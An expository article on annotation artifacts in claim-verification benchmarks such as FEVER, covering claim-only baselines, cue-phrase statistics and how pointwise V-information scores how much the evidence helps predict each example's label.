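# Annotation artifacts in claim-verification benchmarks and their detection with pointwise V-information

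## What a claim-verification benchmark is meant to test

Claim verification, also called fact verification, is the task of deciding whether given evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to settle it. Researchers measure how well models do this for news, political speech and scientific statements with benchmarks, which are large collections of claims, each with evidence and a label that records the correct verdict. For many of these claims, a model can guess the verdict from the claim's wording, or from facts it learned in training, without using the evidence. An annotation artifact is a pattern left by the way a dataset was made that lets a model predict the label without the reasoning the task is meant to test. Pointwise V-information (PVI) measures how much an input helps a model predict the label of a particular example, so researchers can use it to look for individual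 claims that can be guessed without the evidence.

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) pairs the claim "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" with two pieces of evidence. The first, taken from an existing dataset, is "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons", which supports the claim. The second, invented for the example, is "He played for the Giants and no other team", which refutes it. Since the claim is the same in both cases, the label depends on the evidence as well as the claim. Johnson never played for the Giants, but the task is to work out what the evidence implies, so a model that answers from its knowledge of basketball gets the second case wrong.

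Real events also produce such pairs. Schuster and colleagues mention the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title, which was correct until she won one in July 2019. A system that checks the claim against her Wikipedia page should change its verdict once the page includes the win.

An example in a benchmark is a triple (c, E, y), where c is a claim, E is evidence of one or more sentences, and y is the label SUPPORTED, REFUTED or "not enough information" (NEI). *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) represents the verdict as a function of the claim and the observed evidence, y = f(c, E). Three labels are the norm, but *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts 17 of 65 recent datasets that use only true and false, and some others add labels such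 as "partially supported".

NEI means that the available evidence does not settle the claim, which may still be true or false. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) insists on this distinction between the truth of a claim and what the evidence can settle. The guidelines that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) gave their annotators in *FEVER* include the claim "Shakira is Canadian", with evidence that calls her a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer and record producer. The annotators had to choose NEI because a person can hold two citizenships and nothing in the evidence rules out a Canadian one, although most readers would call the claim refuted.

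### How annotators built FEVER

Most of the work on artifacts in claim verification is based on the FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) dataset. FEVER has 185,445 claims, compared with 106 in an earlier dataset for the task from 2014. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (November 2026) still credits FEVER with establishing the standard pipeline for claim verification.

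Thorne and colleagues used the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and split the work into two stages. In the first, an annotator received a random sentence and wrote claims about the subject of its page, each with a single piece of information. Claims written from the sentence alone would have been little more than paraphrases, so the annotator also saw the opening sentence of every page that sentence linked to. For example, an annotator who saw a list of India's neighbours and the first sentence of the article on China could write that India shares a border with the world's most populous country.

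The annotator then altered these claims in six ways: rephrasing the claim, negating it, replacing its verb or object with something similar, replacing it with something dissimilar, making the claim more specific, and making it more general. The guidelines show how "Barack Obama toured the UK" could become a claim that he had never been to the UK, that he visited France, or that he made a state visit to London. Some altered claims stayed true, some became false, and others could not be settled using Wikipedia. In trials, most annotators had trouble negating a claim except by adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this.

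In a separate labelling step, annotators saw a claim and knew which page it concerned, but did not see the sentence it was based on. They searched Wikipedia introductions for relevant sentences. They were instructed to ask whether the selected sentences alone, without their own world knowledge, gave strong reason to think the claim true or false. If so, they recorded the sentences as evidence. If they found nothing sufficient in Wikipedia, they chose NEI and recorded no evidence, so anyone who trains a model on FEVER's NEI claims must first find text to pair with them.

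To measure consistency, Thorne and colleagues had five people label each of 7,506 claims and obtained a Fleiss kappa of 0.6841. Fleiss kappa measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. The figure is respectable given that annotators had to find the evidence themselves. An older dataset for a simpler task, where annotators received the text to judge against, reached 0.7. Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 examples by hand and found only four with a wrong label, so careless labelling is not the main worry.

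The worry about annotation artifacts comes from how the benchmarks assign labels. FEVER's annotators gave each claim one verdict, judged against Wikipedia as a whole. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, call this a global truth label and contrast it with their own dataset, SciFact, where each label applies to a claim and one scientific abstract. Their definition allows one abstract to support a claim and another to refute it, but this never happens in the data, where every claim has a single label.

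The consequence is easy to miss. If each claim occurs with only one label, then the claim determines the label, whatever the definition of the task may be. The Giants sentence is missing from the dataset. A model that has found some route from c to y, by whatever means, can score as well as a model that compares c with E, and the test examples contain nothing to separate the two. (VitaminC, the dataset that Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay built from Wikipedia edits, is a deliberate exception, since it pairs claims with evidence that points in different directions.)

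### Written claims, collected claims and the source of the evidence

FEVER, VitaminC and, less obviously, SciFact all use claims created solely for a dataset. VitaminC has more than 400,000 pairs of claim and evidence. SciFact's 1,409 claims started as sentences in which one scientific article cites another, and annotators rewrote these as self-contained claims. But articles mostly cite work that agrees with what they say, so an expert had to write negations to get refuted claims. Wadden and colleagues call their claims natural. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) lists them as synthetic, which seems the better description when studying artifacts, because the negated claims were written to contradict the originals.

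Other datasets collect claims that people made for their own reasons and that journalists then checked. *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) contains 34,918 claims from 26 fact-checking websites. It keeps each site's verdicts largely unchanged, so it has 165 different labels, including "misattributed" and "grass roots movement!". The evidence for each claim is up to ten of the top Google results for its text. AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull and colleagues) is smaller, with 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and more carefully made. Annotators rewrote the reasoning behind each fact-check as questions and answers, using sources that, as far as the search tool could tell, predate the claim. A fourth label covers conflicting evidence and cherry-picking.

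Collected claims avoid the habits of people asked to invent false ones, but they have a selection effect. Journalists tend to choose false or misleading claims to work on, and 62% of the claims in AVeriTeC's test set are refuted. Real claims can also have patterns in their wording. Augenstein and colleagues describe their baseline without evidence as a model that guesses from surface patterns in the claims.

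Benchmarks also differ in where the evidence comes from. Some supply it with the claim, while others give the system only the claim and leave it to search Wikipedia, a collection of abstracts or the open web. Zerong and colleagues call the first arrangement "claim verification" and the second "fact checking", though they admit that the literature often swaps the terms. SciFact permits both. Wadden and colleagues scored their own system on whether it labelled abstracts correctly and picked out the sentences that justify the label. Its F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 72.7 out of 100 when it received the right abstracts and 46.5 when it had to find them. In the second arrangement, a wrong verdict may result from a failed search. Supplied evidence makes it easier to test whether a model uses what it reads, because an experimenter can keep the claim, remove the evidence and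 see whether the answer changes.

### What accuracy leaves open

The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of examples the model labels correctly. Accuracy means little without the majority-class accuracy, which is the score for always giving the most common label. FEVER's test set has 3,333 claims for each label, so its majority-class accuracy is 33.3%. In its training set, 80,035 of 145,449 claims are SUPPORTED, so always answering SUPPORTED would score 55%. On AVeriTeC's test set, always answering "refuted" scores 62%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore far above the majority-class accuracy on FEVER's test set but slightly below it on AVeriTeC's.

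A model that scores better than guessing has used information from its input, but the score does not show which part. The model may have used the relation between claim and evidence, or only the claim. Schuster and colleagues found in 2019 that a classifier that never saw any evidence reached 61.7% accuracy on FEVER.

FEVER's makers anticipated part of the problem and scored evidence as well as labels. Their first system chose the right label for 50.91% of test claims, but for only 31.87% when a SUPPORTED or REFUTED verdict had to come with correct evidence sentences. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) made this stricter measure, the FEVER score, the main criterion of a public competition. The winning team scored 68.21% on labels alone and 64.21% on the FEVER score. Answering NEI to everything still gives a FEVER score of 33.33%,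 since NEI claims require no evidence. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) similarly counts a verdict as correct only if the accompanying evidence scores above a threshold.

Such measures show that a system found the right evidence, but not that its verdict depended on it. Most competitors in 2018 used one component to select sentences and another to choose the label, and the score does not measure whether the second component used the sentences selected by the first.

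Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested the dependence directly. They asked a language model to label a claim and cite its evidence, deleted the cited sentences, and asked again. The model should then normally answer NEI. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on FEVER claims with their evidence. This version began at 96.18% accuracy and kept about 89% of that accuracy after the deletion. The result somewhat overstates how little the model relies on the evidence, because the experiment left out NEI claims and the further training therefore included no examples with NEI as the answer. But the model as originally released, which did answer NEI fairly often after deletions, still kept over half of its initial 83% accuracy after one deletion and about a third after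 four.

A model can also pass such a test by using parametric knowledge instead of wording. Parametric knowledge consists of facts that the model learned in training and can recall without a source. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that language models can resolve many claims from this knowledge alone.

All of these figures describe whole datasets and do not identify the claims responsible. An accuracy of 61.7% without evidence includes claims that the classifier labelled correctly from cues in the claim itself and claims that it guessed correctly by luck. Studying single claims requires more detail than whether the classifier was right, and its probabilities provide that detail. The surprise of the correct label, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave it. For example, a correct label with a probability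 of one in four has a surprise of 2 bits.

Useful evidence should lower that number for the claim in question. If the number is already close to zero before the model has seen any evidence, the evidence can hardly lower it further. This raises the question of which claims a model can judge without the evidence, and how to identify them.

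## How annotators' habits leave the verdict in the claim

FEVER's annotators began with true sentences from Wikipedia. They made false claims by changing true ones, and the quickest change is to negate the claim. To discourage this, Thorne and colleagues gave them many examples of every kind of change and made the interface highlight any altered claim that contained "not". The dataset still has many claims like "Southpaw hasn't been released yet", about a film that came out in July 2015.

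In *FAVIQ*, Park, Min and colleagues (2021) took a random sample of 30 refuted claims from FEVER and looked for what made each one false. Nine contained an explicit negation, and four used an antonym, as in "Athletics lost the world series in 1989". They could find no reason why anyone would believe another six, including "Mutiny on the Bounty is Dutch", about an American film with no Dutch director, writer or actor. Thirty claims are a small sample, but a reader could make a fair guess at the verdict on many of them without looking anything up.

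Negation predicts that a claim is refuted because annotators negated true sentences to make false ones but had no false sentences to negate into true ones. If they had started with both, "not" would occur about equally often in supported and refuted claims and would not help predict the label. Annotators probably used "only" because it, too, takes little effort, since a true sentence about someone who acts and sings becomes false if it says that the person only acts. Words like these are claim-only cues, meaning words or patterns in a claim that predict its label regardless of the evidence.

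Researchers had found the same fault a year earlier in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), traced the fault to effort-saving habits that crowdworkers fell into when writing hypotheses. Poliak and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, and these beat the majority-class accuracy on six of ten datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019). Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), list "no", "sleeping" and "cat" among the words associated with contradictions. "Sleeping" presumably worked because many premises were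 photograph captions, and a sleeping person cannot be doing most of the things that captions describe.

### Counting the phrases that go with a label

To find the cues in FEVER, Schuster and colleagues counted bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) in the training claims and measured how strongly each one went with each label. The obvious measure is p(l | w), the share of a phrase's occurrences that fall in claims with the label l. But a phrase that occurs once, in a refuted claim, then gets a perfect score of 1. They therefore ranked phrases by local mutual information (LMI), which also takes frequency into account:

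LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

Here p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of the phrase w in claims with label l, and p(l) is the share that are in claims with label l. The logarithm is zero if the phrase appears with the label as often as expected by chance.

Suppose a dataset has a million phrase occurrences, a fifth of them in refuted claims. A phrase that occurs 1,000 times, 800 of them in refuted claims, has an LMI of 0.0008 × log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 0.0011 with natural logarithms. A phrase that occurs once, in a refuted claim, has a higher p(l | w), but its LMI is about 700 times smaller.

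The ten bigrams with the highest LMI for REFUTED in FEVER's training set are listed below, with the share of their occurrences that fall in refuted claims. For comparison, about 20% of all training claims and 33% of all development claims carry that label. (The development set is a separate set of claims for testing models while researchers build them.)

| Bigram | Refuted, training set | Refuted, development set |
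|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| does not | 78% | 68% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 86% | 82% |
| incapable being | 89% | 96% |
| to be | 50% | 65% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |
| not have | 78% | 92% |

Nine of the ten deny or restrict something, and the tenth, "to be", is probably there because of phrases like "yet to be". Six of the nine don't contain the word "not". In the trials before highlighting was added to the interface, most annotators did little more than add "not". The highlighting seems to have led some annotators to deny sentences in other ways, though they still had to start from a true one. However, the examples that Thorne and colleagues provided may have had the same effect.

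The cues for the other labels are weaker. The top bigram for SUPPORTED, "united states", ranks high mainly because it is common. In training, 64% of its occurrences are in supported claims, while 55% of all claims are supported, and the figure for the bigram falls to 44% in the development set. "Person who" is a stronger cue, at 90% in training and 61% in development. It probably comes from annotators who made a true claim more general, which usually leaves it true. Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022), who translated FEVER into Czech, note that FEVER's training set has hundreds of claims of the form "X is a person".

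For NEI the list is close to noise. Only 40% of the occurrences of the top bigram, "worked with", are in NEI claims, and three of the top ten are names that don't occur in the development set (Wyatt Earp, Will Ferrell and Tim Rice). Thorne and colleagues put all claims written from one Wikipedia page into the same part of the dataset, so a model that memorises which names go with which label gains little on new claims.

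A cue distorts a benchmark's scores only if it also holds in the test data. Schuster and colleagues checked this by correlating p(l | w) in the training set with p(l | w) in the development set. For the 50 to 100 most predictive bigrams for REFUTED and SUPPORTED, the correlation was between 0.8 and 0.5, and it dropped at around the 400th bigram. They also estimated that 34.3% of refuted claims, 32.8% of supported claims and 16.2% of NEI claims in the development set contain one of the 1,000 top bigrams for their label. Most claims therefore contain none of the top bigrams for their label, although a model can also combine several weaker hints.

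### Productivity and coverage

LMI is good for ranking phrases, but its values are hard to interpret. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) uses two simpler measures. In its task, a model chooses which of two statements completes an argument, and a cue applies when it occurs in only one of the statements. Coverage is the share of all cases in which the cue applies, and productivity is the share of those cases in which it points to the right answer. In the training data, "not" had a coverage of 0.66 and a productivity of 0.65. A model that used only this word could therefore answer about two thirds of the questions and get about two thirds of those right.

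Derczynski and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to FEVER and its Danish counterpart, and Ullrich and colleagues followed them for Czech. For claims with one label each, the definitions become:

productivity(k) = max over labels c of |A_k ∩ A_c| / |A_k|

coverage(k) = |A_k| / |A|

A is the set of all claims, A_k the set of claims that contain the cue k, and A_c the set of claims with label c. The definition of productivity assumes that each label has the same number of claims, so Ullrich and colleagues averaged over ten random subsamples with balanced labels. With three balanced labels, productivity cannot fall below one third.

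In an invented set of 300 claims, 100 for each label, "never" occurs in ten claims, nine of them refuted, so its productivity is 0.90 and its coverage is 0.03. "Is" occurs in 150 claims, of which 55 are supported, 50 refuted and 45 NEI, so its productivity is 0.37 and its coverage is 0.50.

Someone who guesses at random gets a third of the claims right on average. On the ten claims with "never", guessing gets about 3.3 right and always answering REFUTED gets nine, a gain of 5.7. On the 150 claims with "is", always answering SUPPORTED gets 55 right instead of 50, a gain of five. The two cues raise accuracy over the whole set by nearly the same amount, 1.9 and 1.7 percentage points. In general, a cue used this way adds coverage × (productivity − 1/3) to accuracy.

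CsFEVER, the Czech translation, has a real example of a highly predictive but rare cue. The word "není" ("is not") occurs in 2% of its roughly 127,000 machine-translated claims. Ullrich and colleagues give the word's productivity as 0.57 in their discussion but 0.91 in their table. The table is more likely to be right, since it lists other negated verbs at 0.87 to 0.91, and the discussion may describe an earlier calculation. The word adds about 1.2 points of accuracy if its productivity is 0.91, or about half a point if it is 0.57. Either way, it accounts for very little of what a model could score without evidence.

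Ullrich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a weaker argument. They rank cues by the harmonic mean of productivity and coverage, and argue that negation has a limited effect on the dataset because no negation is in the top five. But this ranking mostly favors common words. The top word, "je" ("is"), has a coverage of 0.24 and a productivity of 0.34, hardly above the floor of one third, so it is worth about 0.2 points, much less than "není" ("is not") in 21st place.

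Counting single words also understates negation in Czech, because Czech attaches it to the verb. "Nebyl" (wasn't), "nemá" (doesn't have) and "nehrál" (didn't play) are separate entries, each with a coverage of 1% or less. Together they may well matter more than any one entry suggests. A neural classifier that splits words into pieces can learn the prefix "ne-" as one cue, but a table of separate words doesn't show how much the classifier would gain from it.

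### What models score without the evidence

A claim-only model avoids the problem of choosing which phrases to count. Researchers train it on claims and labels, without evidence, and test it on new claims. If its accuracy exceeds the majority-class accuracy, the claims contain information about the labels. Comparing its accuracy with that of a full-input model, which receives both claim and evidence, shows how much of the usual score is available without the evidence.

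Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, made this comparison with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on FEVER, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, a collection of political statements with verdicts from fact-checkers. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, ran the claim-only test on their own dataset of 87,026 claims, where the evidence may be table cells as well as sentences. Park and colleagues ran it on FaVIQ, and Schuster and colleagues ran it on the part of VitaminC that comes from real Wikipedia edits. All figures below are accuracies in percent.

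| Benchmark | Claim-only | Majority class | Full input | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three labels | 61.5 | 33.3 | 88.9 | Thorne and Vlachos |
| FEVER, without NEI | 79.1 | 50.0 | 92.2 | Thorne and Vlachos |
| FEVEROUS | 58 | 56 | F1 only | Aly and colleagues |
| VitaminC, real edits | 50 | 50 | 86–89 | Schuster and colleagues |
| FaVIQ, ambiguous questions | 51.3 | 50.0 | 64.9 | Park and colleagues |
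| FaVIQ, regular questions | 59.4 | 50.3 | 74.6 | Park and colleagues |
| MultiFC | 46.0 | not given | 44.8 | Thorne and Vlachos |
| Liar-Plus, all labels | 28.7 | not given | 20.5 | Thorne and Vlachos |
| Liar-Plus, true or false | 72.6 | not given | 70.5 | Thorne and Vlachos |

On FEVER with three labels, the full-input model scores 55.6 points above the majority-class baseline, and the claim-only model achieves about half of that gain. Without the NEI claims, its share of the gain rises to more than two thirds, which is consistent with NEI claims having weak cues. Park and colleagues trained a different model, BART, on claims alone and also reached 79% with two labels.

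The gap between claim-only and full-input models depends on how good the full-input model is. In 2019 it was narrow. The classifier based on BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, scored 61.7% without evidence, eight points behind the 69.7% that the leading system from FEVER's 2018 competition reached with evidence. An older model that Thorne and colleagues had used as a baseline also had the evidence but scored 52.1%, below the BERT classifier.

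Some of these correct answers could come from facts the models had learned from other text. Schuster and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training InferSent, an older type of classifier, once with word representations learned from other text and once with random ones. With the random representations, accuracy on the claims alone fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so most of the advantage over guessing came from patterns in FEVER's own claims.

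#### Datasets designed to have fewer cues

Aly and colleagues knew of FEVER's cues when they designed FEVEROUS. Each annotator wrote three claims from a passage or table, and because people tend to write true claims, the instructions specified whether the first should be true or false, with an even split between the two. During annotation, Aly and colleagues also monitored how strongly words were associated with verdicts, using normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI), which is 0 when two things occur together only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always occur together. They found no strong associations, and their claim-only model beat the majority class by only two points. With the correct evidence supplied, their full-input model reached an F1 of 0.89 for SUPPORTED and 0.87 for REFUTED, but only 0.34 for NEI, which makes up just 5% of the claims.

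One trace of the old habit remained in the third claim, which annotators made by altering one of the first two. These altered claims were associated with the REFUTED label (nPMI 0.23). Aly and colleagues see no problem here because they did not publish which claims are of this type, but a model could still recognise an altered claim by its wording. The small margin over the majority class suggests that their model, at least, rarely did so.

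VitaminC goes further by pairing each claim with contrasting evidence. In the part with real edits, one piece of evidence supports the claim and another refutes it or is inconclusive, and a claim-only model did no better than always answering SUPPORTED. In the part with invented edits, every claim is supported once and refuted once, so no claim-only model can exceed 50% accuracy.

Annotators don't write the claims in FaVIQ. Park and colleagues started with Google queries that had two answers, depending on what the person meant. For example, a question about when a film was made could refer to its shooting in 2000 or its release in 2001. Matching each reading with its own answer gives two true claims, and swapping the answers gives two false ones. A language model then turns all four pairs into sentences. Because each reading and each answer occurs once in a true claim and once in a false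 one, a model can exploit hardly any of the wording, and claim-only accuracy is 51.3%.

The larger part of FaVIQ uses ordinary questions with one answer, and its false claims contain wrong answers from a question-answering system. On this part, the claim-only model reaches 59.4%, over a third of the full-input model's gain. Park and colleagues warn that the system may have left a bias of its own, so cues may come from systems as well as from human annotators. They treat this part mainly as extra training data. The full-input scores on FaVIQ are also low because the model must find its evidence in Wikipedia, a problem unrelated to cues. In a sample of 50 errors on the harder part, 38% came from this search.

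#### Claims that people made for their own reasons

On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the claim-only model beat the model given both the claim and the added text. Adding text can't reduce the information available, since a model can always ignore it, but it may have made training harder. The gaps of one or two points on MultiFC and the two-label Liar-Plus may also be due to chance. Thorne and Vlachos say the pattern arises because the second text in these datasets is not really evidence. Ullrich and colleagues mention a similar case, a dataset of over 31,000 claims in 25 languages, in which evidence from Google searches added little to a claim-only model.

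The missing majority-class figures make these rows hard to interpret. Thorne and Vlachos write that a claim-only model should score 33% if claims contain no information about labels. That holds for FEVER's three balanced labels, but not for datasets with other label sets and uneven label counts. Readers can't tell how much of the 46.0% on MultiFC reflects cues in the claims without knowing how common its most frequent verdicts are.

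They also argue that the cues in collected claims reflect political viewpoints, whereas FEVER's reflect its annotators' shortcuts and are a more serious problem. This distinction matters less for a benchmark than it seems, because a model that learns which sorts of political statement fact-checkers usually reject may have learned something true about politics but still has not checked the statement against any evidence.

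The models behind all these figures date from 2021 or earlier. Later language models have more parametric knowledge, so the scores should be treated as a minimum for how well a model can do with the claim alone. VitaminC's invented edits are an exception because more knowledge doesn't help a model with them.

### What follows from a high or a low score

A high claim-only score proves that the dataset contains a shortcut. It doesn't prove that full-input models take the shortcut, although people often conclude this, because those are different models with different inputs. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) object to this inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* with a thought experiment about teaching a person a task using examples that make cheating possible. If the teacher withholds information the task requires, the person has to cheat to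 do well. A person who has all the information may still learn to do the task properly.

To see how models behave, they trained RoBERTa on SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, and picked examples that a simpler model had labelled correctly. The simpler model either was given only the hypothesis or was largely insensitive to word order. They then kept each hypothesis but rewrote the premise by hand so that a different label became correct. For example, one hypothesis describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this by placing her in a green field, while in the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relies on the hypothesis would give the same label as before and get the new example wrong.

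RoBERTa labelled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples correctly, compared with 91% of ordinary SNLI examples, so it usually took account of the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy on the edited examples as consistently above 70%, but their breakdown gives 42% for edits that changed the correct label from neutral to entailment. The model may therefore have sometimes relied on the hypothesis alone. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude only that a strong score on partial input is a warning sign.

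Elazar and colleagues extended the question to ten datasets and replaced the hand-written edits with an automatic test. They swapped each premise for one from a random other example, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer, and counted how often the model changed its verdict. They didn't simply delete the premise because the model had never seen such inputs in training, and their unfamiliarity might have explained an odd answer. How much models relied on one part of the input varied with the task and the dataset, so the optimistic result for SNLI may not hold elsewhere. As GPT-3 received more examples of the task in its prompt, its accuracy improved but it became less sensitive to the swap.

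Neither study used claim-verification data, but the work on VitaminC did. Schuster and colleagues trained a model on FEVER, then tested it on FEVER claims paired with new evidence that required a different verdict. The model changed its prediction in only 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC examples to the training data raised this to 86%, so the model could learn the task. FEVER-trained models also did badly on a small test set in which cues in the claim don't help predict the verdict. The suspicion that full-input models use the shortcut is therefore at least partly right for FEVER. Some failures to change the verdict may have other causes, since a model can also miss a small edit to the evidence or rely on memorized information.

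Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argued in *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* that a dataset can contain artifacts even if a model given only part of the input fails on it. Some artifacts are visible only when the claim and evidence are read together. For example, supporting evidence naturally shares more words with a claim than refuting evidence does, so Schuster and colleagues asked VitaminC's annotators to avoid copying phrases. Had the annotators copied freely, a model could have counted shared words instead of reasoning, and the claim-only score would still have been 50%.

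A low score may also come from a weak model. When Schuster and colleagues tried different classifiers on the same FEVER claims in 2019, the weakest reached 54% accuracy and the strongest reached 62%.

Accuracy can also hide a cue. In FEVEROUS, about 56% of claims are supported, 39% refuted and 5% NEI. Suppose the shares among claims with a certain word are 49%, 46% and 5%. The word contains information about the verdict, but SUPPORTED is still the best guess, so a model that has learned the cue predicts the same label as one that has not. The difference shows only in the probabilities the model assigns to the labels.

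A score for a whole dataset also does not identify the affected claims, and luck may account for a good share of the correct answers. As a crude approximation, if the claim-only model could reliably classify some FEVER claims and guessed the others with a one-in-three chance of being right, an accuracy of 61.5% would mean that it reliably classified about 42% of the claims and guessed another 19% correctly. Nearly a third of its correct answers would then be luck. Lists of cue phrases do not identify the affected claims either. In FEVER's training set, 17% of the occurrences of "did not" are in claims that are not refuted, while "Mutiny on the Bounty is Dutch" contains no suspicious phrase.

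## How pointwise V-information scores a single example

Pointwise V-information (PVI) is the single-example version of V-information, a measure for whole datasets. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed V-information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* because the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, doesn't account for whether a model could use the information.

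### Information that a model can use

The mutual information between texts and labels is the average surprise at the labels before reading the texts, minus the average surprise afterwards. Shannon's definition assumes the best possible prediction in both cases, however much computation that takes.

If every claim in FEVER were encrypted together with its evidence, the text's mutual information with the labels would stay the same, because unlimited computing power could reverse the encryption. But a classifier trained on the encrypted text would do no better than one that knew only how frequent each label is. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages, which in Shannon's sense contain an opponent's plans even if nobody can break the code. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) imagine a text that gives a user's password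 in hashed form, as a scrambled string that nobody knows how to reverse efficiently. In principle the string leaves only a few possible passwords, but it doesn't help a language model predict the password. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the output of a strong random number generator looks random to any observer who has limited computing power and lacks the secret starting value, even though a program produced it.

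Xu and colleagues therefore consider only predictors in a predictive family V, a set of models that take an input x, or an empty input ∅, and return a probability for each label. The notation f[x](y) means the probability that model f gives to label y when it receives x. For example, V could be all the classifiers that fine-tuning (further training) can produce from BERT.

The V-entropy of the labels is the lowest average surprise that models in V can reach without an input. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest they can reach with one:

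H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[ −log2 f[∅](Y) ]

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log2 f[X](Y) ]

E is the average over the distribution the examples come from, and "inf" is the lowest value that models in V can reach or approach. V-information is the difference between the two entropies:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear regression models with a fixed amount of noise, it equals R² multiplied by the variance of the outcome. V-information is close to zero for the encrypted version of FEVER when V is a family of ordinary language models, and decrypting the text would raise it. In Shannon's theory, by contrast, no processing of a text can increase its information about the labels.

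The family V must also meet a condition called optional ignorance. If some model in V can output a distribution P over the labels, V must also contain a model that outputs P for every input, including the empty one. A neural network can usually do this with some weights set to zero, so that the input has no effect. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) state in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that most neural models meet the condition if fine-tuning can change all their weights.

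Because of this condition, V-information cannot be negative. Let P be the best prediction that models in V can make without an input. V also contains a model that outputs P whatever input it receives, so its average surprise is H_V(Y). The best model with the input does at least as well, so H_V(Y | X) is at most H_V(Y).

### The formula for one example

Ethayarajh and colleagues apply the same subtraction to a single input x with the correct label y:

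PVI(x → y) = log2 g′[x](y) − log2 g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the model in V with the lowest average surprise when it receives inputs, and g, called the null model, is the one with the lowest average surprise on empty inputs. In claim verification, g′ is usually a full-input model. Because the null model receives only empty inputs, it can learn only how frequent each label is. The average PVI over the whole distribution is the V-information.

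With three equally frequent labels, the null model gives each a probability of 1/3, so the correct label has a surprise of log2 3, or 1.585 bits. If a full-input model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, the surprise falls to 0.152 bits, and the PVI is 1.585 − 0.152 = 1.433 bits. Equivalently, the input has made the correct label 2.7 times as probable, and log2 2.7 is 1.433, since each bit of PVI represents a doubling of the probability.

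| Probability of the correct label, given the input | PVI in bits, if the null model gives 1/3 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.570 |
| 0.90 | 1.433 |
| 0.50 | 0.585 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −1.737 |
| 0.01 | −5.059 |

An example scores at most 1.585 bits, when the model is certain of the correct label, but a confident mistake can lower the score without limit. In the average, one example where the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 cancels out three and a half examples where it gives 0.90.

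### Training the two models

In practice, nobody knows the best models in V, so researchers estimate them by training:

1. Fine-tune a copy of a model such as BERT on the training inputs and their labels. This gives g′.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the same labels, but with an empty string as every input. This gives g.
3. For each held-out example, take the base-2 logarithm of the probability that each model gives to the correct label, and subtract g's from g′'s. This is the example's PVI.
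4. Average the scores to estimate the V-information of the dataset.

Training needs no special method because cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, is the average surprise of the correct labels. Held-out examples matter because a model can memorise a training example and give its label a high probability without learning anything that applies to other examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that such overfitting lowers the estimates sooner than it lowers accuracy. They trained four models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the end, V-information on the test set was at its lowest for all four, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak, because the models had become less sure of the correct labels long before they began to choose wrong ones.

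Researchers have since changed several of these steps. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, replaces the null model with label frequencies from the training data, a reasonable shortcut because a null model can learn only those frequencies. The study also splits the data into five parts and trains five classifiers, each on a different four, so that every comment gets a score from a classifier that did not train on it. The same method would work for scoring every claim in a benchmark.

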